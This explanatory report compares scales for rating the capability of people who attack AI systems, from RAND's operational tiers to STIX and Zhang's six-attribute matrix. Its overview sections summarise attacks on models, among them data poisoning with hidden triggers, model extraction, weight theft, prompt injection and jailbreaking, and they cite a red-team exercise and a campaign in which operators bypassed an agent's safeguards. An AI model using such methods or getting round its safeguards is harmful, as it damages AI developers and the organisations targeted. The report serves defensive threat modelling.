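# Profiling the Sophistication of Attackers of AI Systems

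## What an attacker profile is and who attacks AI systems

An attacker profile is a written estimate of one attacker's capability and aims, with the evidence for it. The attacker, also called a "threat actor" or "adversary" by security specialists, may be a person or a group. Capability means the attacker's skill, knowledge, people, money, time, tools and access. Companies and government departments use profiles to plan the defence of their computer networks, and organisations that build or run AI systems need them for the same purpose.

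An attacker profile helps an organisation decide how much defence to buy. The American research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 routes by which someone could steal the weights of a leading AI model, the learned numbers that determine what the model can do. Its researchers asked experts how feasible each route is for five tiers of attacker, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of leading states. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the lower three tiers but feasible for at least one of the top two. An organisation that fears only the lower three tiers can ignore those eight, but one that expects an attack by a state service needs to defend against them with more than the measures that keep amateurs out.

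Attacker profiles are useful because defending against everyone is burdensome. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five tiers to a different asset, the techniques and design know-how behind AI models. It sets out a security level for each tier, meaning a set of defences meant to withstand attackers up to that tier. The two lowest levels are ordinary good practice. The two highest involve isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, some of which a company may be unable to arrange without a government's help. A company that adopted these measures against attackers who never came would have slowed its own research for nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore ask what it would take to secure a given insight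 "against an adversary with capability level Y". A profile is an attempt to estimate Y, which can differ between assets in the same company. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Analysts try to distinguish an attacker's capability from intent and opportunity. Intent is what the attacker wants and how badly. Opportunity is the opening that the target offers, such as an unpatched server or a careless supplier. Rheinwerk Computing, a technical publisher, illustrates the difference with an attack on an energy company. The attacker's infrastructure looks ordinary, but the attacker spends six months patiently collecting data, which suggests a state rather than a ransomware gang. An analyst who looked only at the tools would miss this evidence of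 intent. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, sorts hostile activity mostly by intent for its reporting. This helps identify who might attack, but is much less useful for judging what they could do.

RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that one operation succeeds by a given route. Success requires that the target has the weakness, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk, so a single score combines all three. This makes sense for deciding which defences to require. But a low score does not necessarily mean that the attackers lack skill, since they may just think the risk is too high.

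Sophistication is narrower than capability because it covers only skill. An attacker can have skill without money, or enough money to buy tools that its staff barely understand. RAND lists funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access to the target and infrastructure as separate ways in which attackers differ, but combines them into one scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification. Combining them obscures the differences between attackers with different strengths. For example, a well-funded attacker can buy a great many queries to a model, but money alone will not enable it to find a flaw that nobody has found before.

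Sophistication is also a poor guide to harm. When the British internet provider TalkTalk lost customer data in 2015, it described the criminals as "very smart", but they were teenagers using an old, well-known method. Axios' *The myth of the sophisticated hacker* (2019) describes a harmful but technically crude attack on Britain's Labour Party and lists many other victims who used the word "sophisticated". According to The Cipher Brief, victims do this because they may get a larger insurance payout if the intruder looks formidable, while security companies compete for attention and journalists rarely have the forensic data to check. The word "sophisticated" in a press release is therefore almost worthless as evidence about the attacker.

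Some data also suggest that an attacker's technical skill is a poor proxy for the danger they pose. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave each account a risk score that combined the attacker's threat profile, the AI model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. When they removed technical skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The exact figure may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one company's scoring scheme and one set of attackers, all of whom were caught.

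### The main attacks on AI systems

What counts as a capable attacker depends on the attack. Six kinds come up again and again, and they demand quite different things.

An attacker using misleading inputs alters an image, a file or a piece of text so that a model misjudges it. For example, altered malware may get past a malware detector. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that researchers often publish their attack code. An attacker who uses this code mainly needs a way to submit inputs and enough skill to adapt the code to an unfamiliar model.

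An attacker poisons training data by planting or altering examples so that the trained model makes errors or misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears. The main hurdle is gaining access to the training process or to an outside dataset that the developer will later use.

An attacker can also copy a model without breaking in, by sending it many queries and training a second model on the replies. This is called model extraction. It requires an account, money for queries and computing, and some skill in machine learning.

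An attacker who steals a model's weights has the model itself. Stealing them usually requires breaking into a guarded network or recruiting an insider, and the methods RAND lists range from cracking passwords to bribery and military takeover. Top state services matter more for this attack than for any other. Stolen weights are valuable because running a model costs far less than making one. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

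In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This can take very little money and no knowledge of how models work inside, only a way to get text in front of the system. What the attacker gains depends on what the system is allowed to do. MITRE points out that AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, commonly hold wider permissions than ordinary user accounts.

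Bypassing safeguards, or jailbreaking, means getting a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. An ordinary account and persistence are often enough. If a model's weights are public, an attacker with more technical skill can retrain it to stop refusing.

Attackers can combine these attacks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team, employees who play the attacker, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They built a copy of the model from its answers, looked for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used those to make the real model approve requests it should have rejected, all without touching its code. A profile based only on whether an attacker could break into the network would have missed this. RAND's scores are limited in a similar way because they concern theft of weights, so RAND left out data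 poisoning and most prompt injection. Applying an attacker's rating for one kind of attack to another therefore requires an argument.

### Attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with AI

In all six cases the AI system is the target. When attackers use AI as a tool, the target can be anything, such as a bank, a ministry or an AI company. Jailbreaking can involve both kinds of attack, because people often bypass a model's safeguards to use it against somebody else. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human operators bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Code agents and had them carry out much of the work against roughly 30 organisations, according to the campaign's entry as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre within MITRE.

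Profiles of people who might attack AI systems rely heavily on evidence about people who attack with AI, partly because recorded attacks on AI systems are scarce. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 89 real-world attack scenarios against machine-learning systems and another that counted 11,497 cybersecurity incidents of all kinds in about eighteen months. The studies counted different things, so the ratio means little, but the gap is very large. The paper adds that many attacks on AI go unreported. Companies that sell access to models, by contrast, can observe attackers using them. Guru and colleagues had 13,873 observed actions from the 832 accounts they studied.

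A better reason is that the skills overlap. Someone who can move through a company's network with a model's help already has much of the ability needed to steal model weights. Some of that ability may be uplift, meaning capability the attacker gained from the model. The inference is much weaker for the other attacks. Guru and colleagues sorted their observations using a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, so their results give little idea of which account holders could corrupt a training set.

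### Ratings, threat intelligence and the two catalogues

Profiles often start with a questionnaire made of Likert items, which are statements that people rate on an ordered scale, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One item might be "This attacker can write its own tools when published ones fail."

The answers form an ordinal scale, which means that a 4 is more than a 3, but nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. RAND's feasibility scores, also from 1 to 5, are ordinal. Arithmetic on such scores is risky. Suppose one attacker scores 5 for skill and 1 for money, and another scores 1 for skill and 5 for money. Both average 3, which hides the difference that a defender would want to know about.

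Analysts can check such ratings against threat intelligence. CREST (2024), a membership body for the security industry, defines threat intelligence as processed and analysed information about adversaries' intent and capability that helps to mitigate the threat. Under this definition, a log of failed logins becomes intelligence only after somebody has worked out who was probably behind them and what those people could try next. The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019) describes departments that use threat intelligence to work out who means them harm and then choose defences accordingly.

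Much of this intelligence uses the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour on computer networks. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) define a tactic as the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack and a technique as a way of reaching that aim. Many techniques divide into more specific sub-techniques. Procedures are the exact ways in which particular attackers have carried out a technique, and separate pages describe the known groups. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the part on company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 178 groups (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

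MITRE ATLAS is the companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it is separate because traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI opens. The two catalogues still overlap heavily, as 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which means gaining some level of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in for the target model. According to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, ATLAS had 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in August 2026.

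One entry from each catalogue shows the family resemblance.

| | ATT&CK: Phishing | ATLAS: Extract AI Model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | T1566 | AML.T0024.002 |
| Place in the catalogue | Technique under the tactic Initial Access, with four sub-techniques | Sub-technique of Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| What the attacker does | Sends deceptive messages to gain access to a victim's systems | Queries a private model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers |
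| Systems concerned | Windows, macOS, Linux, office software and others | Predictive, generative and agentic AI |
| Evidence of use | Named groups and malware, each with references | Maturity label: "Realized" |

The bottom row is the one that matters for profiling. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) lists both Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, and INC Ransom, a criminal gang. Because spies and extortionists both use phishing, an analyst can infer little from it about who is responsible for an attack, and Strom and colleagues advise against identifying a group from its techniques alone. ATLAS uses maturity labels to grade the evidence behind a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" to mean that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.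 ATLAS therefore includes attacks that only researchers have carried out.

### Where the evidence for a profile comes from

A profile can draw on expert judgement, an organisation's own records and public catalogues. Expert judgement covers the widest range of capabilities, since an expert can estimate what a state service could do even if nobody has caught it doing so, but such estimates are also where judgement is least reliable. RAND interviewed 32 experts, and those who commented on the scores agreed far more about the lower three tiers than about the top two. Most of them said they were uncertain about the attacks specific to AI.

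An organisation's own records show what attackers did to its systems, in order and in detail, including failed attempts that no public report would mention. But they cover only the attackers who targeted that organisation and were noticed. Even in a rich archive, some cases lack enough detail to use. The 832 accounts, for example, were only those banned accounts about which Anthropic's investigators knew enough to classify the techniques. A firm that has just deployed its first AI system may have no such records.

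Public catalogues pool the experience of many victims, so they contain attackers that a given organisation has never encountered. But they include only attacks that somebody detected and then published. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A catalogue is therefore good evidence that a group could use a documented technique at least once, but very weak evidence that a state service is unable to use a technique missing from its record.

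## Choosing a scale of attacker capability

Rating an attacker requires first deciding what the rating should measure. Standards bodies, laboratories and government advisers have published many scales. Most run from an amateur with borrowed tools to the intelligence service of a major state, but the levels in between measure different things. Some scales measure skill alone, others include money, staff, motive or persistence, and one measures only the trouble an attacker has recently caused. Level 1 is the most dangerous on one scale and the least dangerous on most others. An analyst converting a rating from one scale to another therefore has to check the definitions.

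### Scales of skill

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, ranked attackers in six tiers in its 2013 report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. The tiers form three ascending pairs, based on what attackers can do with vulnerabilities, which are exploitable flaws in software or hardware. Attackers in tiers I and II exploit known vulnerabilities, using other people's code in tier I and their own tools in tier II. Attackers in tiers III and IV discover new vulnerabilities, and tier IV consists of organised, well-funded teams of criminals or state employees. Tiers V and VI are for states that can create vulnerabilities, for example by interfering with a commercial product while its maker is designing or building it. A tier VI state can also combine such operations with the rest of its military and intelligence power.

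The standards body OASIS maintains STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. *STIX v2.1* (2021) has a similar scale, with seven possible values for an attacker's sophistication.

| STIX 2.1 level | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| None | Runs tools without understanding them; cannot launch a targeted attack |
| Minimal | Uses well-known scripts against known weaknesses; depends on others for tools and plans |
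| Intermediate | Uses attack toolkits proficiently, plans the attack and makes small changes to the tools |
| Advanced | Builds tools for publicly known vulnerabilities, but depends on others to find them |
| Expert | Attacks unknown vulnerabilities and creates tools from scratch |
| Innovator | Discovers new vulnerabilities and develops new kinds of attack, typically in a well-funded team |
| Strategic | Creates vulnerabilities in products during design, manufacture or supply; state actors only |

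OASIS uses this field only for skill and records resources separately, because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money or equipment, while a crude one may be backed by an organised crime ring. The resource field has six values: individual, club, contest, team, organization and government. *Attack Resource Level*, a repost of that part of an earlier version of the standard, traces the values to a library of attacker types that Intel published in 2007.

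The last two rows of the table don't keep skill separate from resources. "Innovator" and "strategic" describe who employs the attacker and how well funded they are, as well as what they can do. A penniless researcher who invents a new kind of attack fits "innovator" badly, even though OASIS gives almost exactly this person as its reason for separating skill from resources. This is probably because several of the definitions follow the Defense Science Board's tiers nearly word for word, and the board never tried to separate skill from funding. The rest of the "innovator" entry repeats the definition in STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, an older version of the list.

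In August 2016 the draft of STIX had only five levels: none, novice, practitioner, expert and innovator. Bret Jordan, who helped to edit the standard, thought the list was much too short. In *Threat Actor Sophistication Levels*, a thread on the OASIS mailing list, Jordan (2016) proposed ten levels, including "operator", "technician", "architect" and "specialist". Several of these are closer to jobs than to degrees of skill. An architect designs the infrastructure for an attack and a specialist might write malware, and it isn't obvious which is more sophisticated.

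Maroney (2016) replied in the same thread that ten levels might be too many for "what are ultimately subjective assertions an analyst will make". He asked whether the group could find objective criteria for each level. He also struck out one of Jordan's criteria, that an operator contributes to a larger organisation, because it did not distinguish the levels. Another member recommended the Defense Science Board's approach.

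The final version partly does what Maroney wanted. For most levels it lists short criteria that investigators can sometimes establish from evidence, such as whether the attacker exploits known or unknown vulnerabilities and whether they can make their own tools. But "proficient knowledge of the tools" appears at three consecutive levels, so it cannot help an analyst choose between them, and OASIS does not define "proficient". Two analysts with the same evidence could still reasonably disagree by a level.

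### Scales that add resources and motive

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, built its Generic Threat Matrix to replace labels such as "hacktivist" and "nation state", which it thought encouraged analysts to fall back on preconceptions. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), in *Cyber Threat Metrics*, describe eight levels, with level 1 the most capable. Each level is a combination of values on six attributes, which form two families:

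- Commitment consists of intensity (how far the attacker will go and what they will risk), stealth, and the time they can devote to preparing an attack.
- Resources consist of the number of technical personnel, their knowledge, and access, meaning the ability to get a member of the group inside a restricted system.

Sandia's matrix has eight levels, from level 1, where an attacker has the highest value on every attribute, to level 8, where an attacker has the lowest. It measures personnel in rough orders of magnitude ("ones", "tens", "tens of tens" and "hundreds"). It rates stealth and knowledge qualitatively, with separate knowledge ratings for computers and physical systems. Real attackers often won't match any level exactly, in which case the analyst picks the closest one. Sandia deliberately put large gaps between levels so that an attacker would rarely be equally close to two.

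The list does not include money. Mateski and colleagues treat funding as a multiplier because money's value changes over time and is hard to translate into capability. Funding can raise an attacker's knowledge or access, but it does not change their level. It can also reduce an attribute, since a group that buys help from outsiders becomes easier to detect.

Mateski and colleagues say that no attribute in the matrix inherently depends on another, but they also say that groups with more technical personnel will necessarily have greater intensity, knowledge and access, and that very small groups will not have high knowledge. Eight levels may be enough if these rules hold, because the attributes would then mostly rise and fall together. Otherwise, a lone expert, who has high knowledge but no other personnel, would not fit any level well.

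*How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* (Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart) describes MITRE's Cyber Prep method, which keeps more of the differences between attackers. It rates capability, intent and targeting separately, each from 1 to 5. Capability covers resources, expertise and opportunity. An attacker at level 1 has very limited resources, expertise and opportunity, one at level 3 has enough for several successful attacks, and one at level 5 can create opportunities for continuous, coordinated attacks. Intent ranges from defacing a website to destroying an organisation's ability to do its work. Targeting ranges from attacking whoever happens to be vulnerable to persistently pursuing one organisation, including its suppliers and particular employees.

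The organisation then has to combine the three ratings into one threat level and match its defences to that level. Bodeau and colleagues do not prescribe a method, and one of their examples shows how much the result can vary. A deranged individual who is fixated on a government agency but has no training in computing is rated 1 for capability, 5 for intent and 3 for targeting. A cautious organisation that takes the highest rating calls this a level 5 threat. An organisation that takes the lowest rating, or considers only capability, calls it level 1. An organisation that assumes determined attackers will acquire better means, up to a point, calls it level 3. All three start from the same ratings, so the differences between their threat levels mainly reflect their attitudes to risk.

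This is a reason to keep intent out of a capability score. In another of Bodeau and colleagues' examples, a friendly state with highly skilled hackers and no wish to attack gets capability 5 and intent 1. An organisation might sensibly decide not to defend against that state, but it should not record the state as unskilled.

The 2012 revision of SP 800-30, the risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a capability table with nearly the same wording, and separate tables for intent and targeting. It gives each of its five capability levels a range on a scale from 0 to 100: very low is 0 to 4, low is 5 to 20, moderate is 21 to 79, high is 80 to 95 and very high is 96 to 100. These numbers make the ratings look much more precise than they are. The moderate band covers more than half the scale, and the definitions don't help an analyst decide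 between 30 and 70. Both NIST and Cyber Prep use adjectives like "limited", "moderate" and "significant" without saying how much money or expertise each one means, so Maroney's objection to STIX applies even more strongly to them.

### Scales of operations and of impact

RAND's five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5, quantify most of those adjectives. The table gives the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them. Each budget is an upper limit for one operation.

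| Tier | Comparable to | Duration | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target |
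| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state powers such as legal cover and interception of communications |
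| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These tiers rate operations, so the same group of hackers can run an OC3 operation against a target it cares about and an OC2 operation against one it doesn't. Top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An AI company that expects a hostile state to be interested in its models therefore has to estimate how interested the state is, because that determines whether the company faces an operation of 100 people or 1,000. RAND does not rate intent separately, but the attacker's priorities affect the tier of the operation.

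RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, and each tier includes the capacities of the tiers below it. The tier titles are only examples, and the definitions take precedence. For example, a criminal gang that can match only one capable professional working for a few weeks belongs in OC2, even if the title of OC3 seems to describe it.

The phrase "comparable to" has become more useful since 2024. If one person with a team of AI agents can do what ten experienced professionals could do in several months, with similar infrastructure, the operation belongs in OC3. Sandia's matrix rates personnel by the number of people in the group, so it would give the same person the lowest value.

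The budgets need more caution. RAND points out that an attack that would cost an outsider $500,000 to develop may cost a state very little, because the state already has reusable tools. An analyst who adds up the visible costs of a state's operation will therefore tend to rate its capability too low. Sandia leaves money out for a similar reason, but RAND's definitions reduce the problem by listing existing infrastructure separately from the budget.

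CERT-EU's *Cyber Threat Intelligence framework* has four "threat actor levels", which rank actors by their observed activity rather than their capability. A critical actor has caused at least one significant incident at an EU institution during the period under review. A high actor has been responsible for some less serious activity affecting an institution. Medium and low actors have affected only the institutions' surroundings, such as their suppliers, partners or host countries. A medium actor has affected two or more elements of these surroundings, and a low actor has affected one. An unskilled group could therefore be rated critical after one lucky attack, while a leading intelligence service that stayed quiet or escaped notice would have no level. The levels are reasonable for CERT-EU's purpose of deciding which adversaries deserve attention, but they indicate almost nothing about what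 an attacker could do next.

### How AI developers describe attackers

AI developers need a vocabulary of this kind for their safety policies, which state what dangerous capabilities a model might have and which safeguards the developer would then add. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, examines the policies of the twelve leading developers that had published one by April 2026. It extracts every description of the people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

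The descriptions vary widely. Magic, a small developer of coding models, imagines an attacker with the talent of a good computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Meta refers to "a group with extensive resources" and OpenAI to "professional hackers". The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attackers for either weapons or cyberattacks, while Anthropic's describe some for weapons only. Among the extracted passages, only Google DeepMind's mention a published scale, RAND's OC3. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have mostly published nothing of this kind, although they cannot withdraw a model once it is released.

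Two policies can use different labels for similar attackers. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft gives an education in the same subjects as its example of a "medium-skilled" attacker. A reader who compared the two policies by their adjectives would think they described different people.

The kind of attacker a company imagines affects how it tests its models. Zhang notes that an evaluator must decide whether to give a model 5 attempts at a harmful task or 100, and the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker has. If two companies imagine different attackers, their results aren't comparable, and readers may not notice. Zhang compares this to ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where researchers found that the scores of six agencies correlated at only 0.38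 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies chose to rate accounted for 38% of the divergence. The analogy is suggestive, but nobody has measured how much assessments of attackers diverge.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's solution is to rate six attributes separately and never combine them. The result is a vector, a list of ratings in a fixed order.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
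|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Basic: prompts models through existing interfaces | Intermediate: deploys and controls own copy of a model | Advanced: builds workflows and infrastructure around models | Expert: alters model weights directly | Pioneer: redefines what people think possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed: no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows concepts, can follow protocols | Educated: some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out and troubleshoots work independently | Authoritative: intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
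| Organisational capacity (C) | Siloed: one person, or a cluster of two to four, doing everything | Group: about 4 to 12 people, informal leadership | Specialised: 12 to 30, defined roles | Structured: 30 to 100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, formal knowledge management |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: own purpose-built infrastructure | Extensive: large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
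| Financial capacity (F) | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | High: $1 million to $10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: 24 hours to 1 week | Deliberate: 1 week to 1 month | Sustained: 1 to 6 months | Enduring: over 6 months |

Zhang designed the matrix to describe people who misuse AI models, so "technical sophistication" means skill with AI, while skill at breaking into networks comes under domain knowledge. Both rows matter for attackers of AI systems, because stealing model weights mainly takes skill at breaking into networks, while poisoning training data takes more skill with AI.

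Zhang based his choice of attributes on four earlier works, including RAND's tiers and a study of how attackers might develop biological weapons. He then took the tiers for each attribute from whatever research he could find. The tiers for technical sophistication adapt the STIX levels to AI. Those for domain knowledge draw on theories of how people progress from novice to expert, and on studies of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that weapons makers cannot get from documents. The organisational capacity tiers follow a model of terrorist groups that its author had applied to 254 cases. The infrastructure tiers depend on whether the attacker has access to restricted resources, whether they control them, and at what scale.

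The money tiers have the most concrete basis. Zhang looked for clusters in what attackers had spent, in 2026 dollars, and checked them against current prices for computing, laboratories and hacking tools. The stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 cost at most about $75. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, which makes them "moderate", and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. In a study of forty jihadist plots in western Europe, nearly all fell in the two lowest tiers. There are few cases at the top, and Zhang calls the highest tier preliminary. Most of these cases are terrorist attacks, so they are weak evidence of what people spend on attacking AI systems.

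The time tiers rest on weaker evidence. One source is a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which 272 had usable dates. About 5% of those 272 involved less than a day's planning, and the quartiles for planning time were 20, 95 and 285 days. The other source is the security company Mandiant's data on how long intruders stayed in a network before being detected, with a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data measures preparation while Mandiant's measures the intrusion itself, and he uses both only as rough proxies. Mandiant's figures also depend on how quickly defenders notice an intrusion, so a short stay may be due more to good defence than to an impatient attacker. Three of Zhang's boundaries, at one week, one month and six months, match the bands in which he reports Mandiant's figures, but none matches the terrorism quartiles. He added the two shortest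 tiers partly because AI may speed up attacks.

Nobody has yet shown that different people would give the same attacker the same ratings. Zhang's only test of his taxonomy was to check it himself against eight objective and five subjective conditions from the literature on taxonomies, which he judged satisfied. His two examples suggest that raters would have trouble applying the definitions. He rates a radicalised microbiology researcher S2 for technical sophistication, which requires running one's own model, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is S1. He rates a criminal group S3 but describes its fluency with AI as intermediate, which is his name for S2. He also rates the group I3, which is for attackers who control their infrastructure, although the group rents its infrastructure. Three of his twelve ratings therefore fit his own definitions poorly.

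### One number or several

Suppose an expert in machine learning works alone, has a few hundred dollars and an ordinary computer, knows a little about network security, and is willing to spend several months attacking an AI company. This person is roughly [S4, P2, C1, I1, F1, T4] in Zhang's matrix. They have no obvious place on RAND's scale, because their budget suggests OC1, the duration of the attack suggests OC3, and the definitions of the lower tiers barely mention machine learning, which is their main strength.

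Either number would mislead the company. If it chooses OC1, it may conclude that basic precautions are enough and overlook someone who could devise a new way to fool its models. If it chooses OC3, it will pay for defences against a gang with $1 million and major attack infrastructure, which this person could never have tested. OC2 falls between the two and would still describe the attacker wrongly. The vector at least shows that this attacker is dangerous to the model and much less dangerous to the network.

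Insiders are even harder to place on a scale, because their main asset is access. RAND puts them in OC3 with criminal gangs, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that robust defence against either group takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. That is a sensible reason to group the defences, but it makes OC3 a poor description of an insider. Bodeau and colleagues list domestic insiders as typical level 2 adversaries, but in an example they give a disgruntled system administrator a capability score of 4. The STIX sophistication field leaves access out. Zhang's matrix does include it, although classing it as a kind of infrastructure is a little odd.

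A vector also has drawbacks. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 different profiles, too many for any organisation to design a set of defences for each. A vector also doesn't always show which of two attackers is more capable. Zhang's researcher scores higher than his criminal group on domain knowledge and time but lower on the other four attributes, so the matrix doesn't show which of them to worry about first. Zhang considers the two about equally capable overall but thinks they call for different tests: planning tasks with expert participants for the researcher, and tests of how well a model supplies missing knowledge for the group.

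There is also a reasonable argument that a ladder is good enough. Mateski and colleagues point out that an analyst with a short list of levels only has to find the closest one, which is much easier than searching a large space and is usually good enough. How much information the ladder loses depends on how often real attackers are strong in one respect and weak in another. If money, skill and staff nearly always come together, a single number captures most of what matters. The works that define these scales give examples and assumptions about how often attackers are mixed in this way, but no count. I would not base policy on my guess, but there are reasons to expect many mixed cases among attackers of AI systems, because criminals can buy tools they could not write, and AI models can give one person some of the abilities of a team.

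A single row of a vector can also mix separate attributes. For example, an online forum of fifty people with no leader is the same size as Zhang's fourth organisational tier but has a very different structure. Adding rows would fix this problem, but it would also give people more ratings to disagree about.

### Which scale to use

An organisation deciding how strongly to protect model weights or research secrets should use RAND's tiers. RAND gives each tier an explicit budget, headcount and duration, and has matched a security level to it. The organisation should write down which operation it has in mind, since "a state" could mean OC4 or OC5. It should also treat insiders separately, even though they share a tier with criminal gangs.

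For other attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, prompt injection or copying a model through its public interface, a vector is better. Zhang's matrix is the most complete starting point, but it needs two changes. Access to the target should have its own row, because an attacker's route to the training data or the model often matters more than their equipment. The analyst should also rate domain knowledge for the specific attack, since expertise in biology doesn't help someone break into a server. Zhang allows ranges such as T1 to T3, which reflect uncertainty better than a single tier when there is little evidence. The matrix also suits developers who test models before release, which is what Zhang made it for.

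Organisations that exchange threat intelligence should use STIX, because other people's software can read its fields. They should fill in both the sophistication and the resource field, and give the evidence for each in the accompanying text. The Defense Science Board's tiers are useful for a quick first judgement, because they classify attackers by whether they use, find or create vulnerabilities. An organisation that already follows NIST's risk guidance can keep NIST's five levels if it adds its own definitions of words like "moderate", preferably in dollars and numbers of people. Cyber Prep better suits a board deciding how much risk to accept, provided everyone uses the same rule to combine the three ratings. A security team choosing which groups to track this month can use levels like CERT-EU's.

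Many organisations will need two of these scales. A profile can hold the full vector of attributes, and the analyst can convert it to a RAND tier when choosing defences against theft. The order matters because the analyst cannot recover the attributes from a tier.

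## Writing and scoring the questionnaire

A questionnaire helps raters score an attacker on a scale by making them all consider the same attributes and showing when they have skipped one. Zhang compares a completed matrix to the analysis plan that medical researchers write before a trial, since both commit people to their assumptions before they see any results. Analysts should choose the rule for combining the answers just as early. Different rules can rank different attackers first, so an analyst who has already seen the answers could pick a rule to get the ranking they want.

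### Writing the items

Each form should cover one attacker, described as specifically as possible. "A contractor who can log in to the training cluster" is better than "insiders", which would also include a receptionist. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, has the system's owner pick one attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, and answer every question with that attacker in mind. In one case, the attacker is someone who can post product reviews on a shopping site by posing as a buyer.

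The items should be about facts that somebody could check. *Graph of Effort* (2025) is a method for estimating how much effort an attacker needs to use AI at each stage of an attack. It deliberately avoids ratings like "low" and "high", and the analyst instead answers a tree of yes-or-no questions. If ready-made AI tools exist for that stage, the effort is 0. If not, the analyst checks whether suitable datasets or training setups exist, and the effort rises with each "no". Two analysts can still disagree, for example because one hasn't heard of a tool, but they can settle this by finding the tool, unlike a disagreement over whether an attacker's skill is "high".

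A single factual question can have a large effect on a score. *ProfiLLM* (2025), a method for inferring how much chatbot users know about computer security, includes a questionnaire with three questions on each of 23 subjects. For two of the questions, people rate their own knowledge and understanding from 1 to 5. The third is about something they have done, such as giving a device a fixed network address, and "yes" counts as 5 and "no" as 1. The score for the subject is the average of the three, so someone who answers 3 to both self-ratings scores either 3.7 or 2.3, depending on the third answer. Attackers won't rate themselves on a defender's form, so an attacker profile has to rely on questions about what they have done. Graded answers are better than "yes" or "no" for these questions because they reduce the effect of one lucky success or one missing record.

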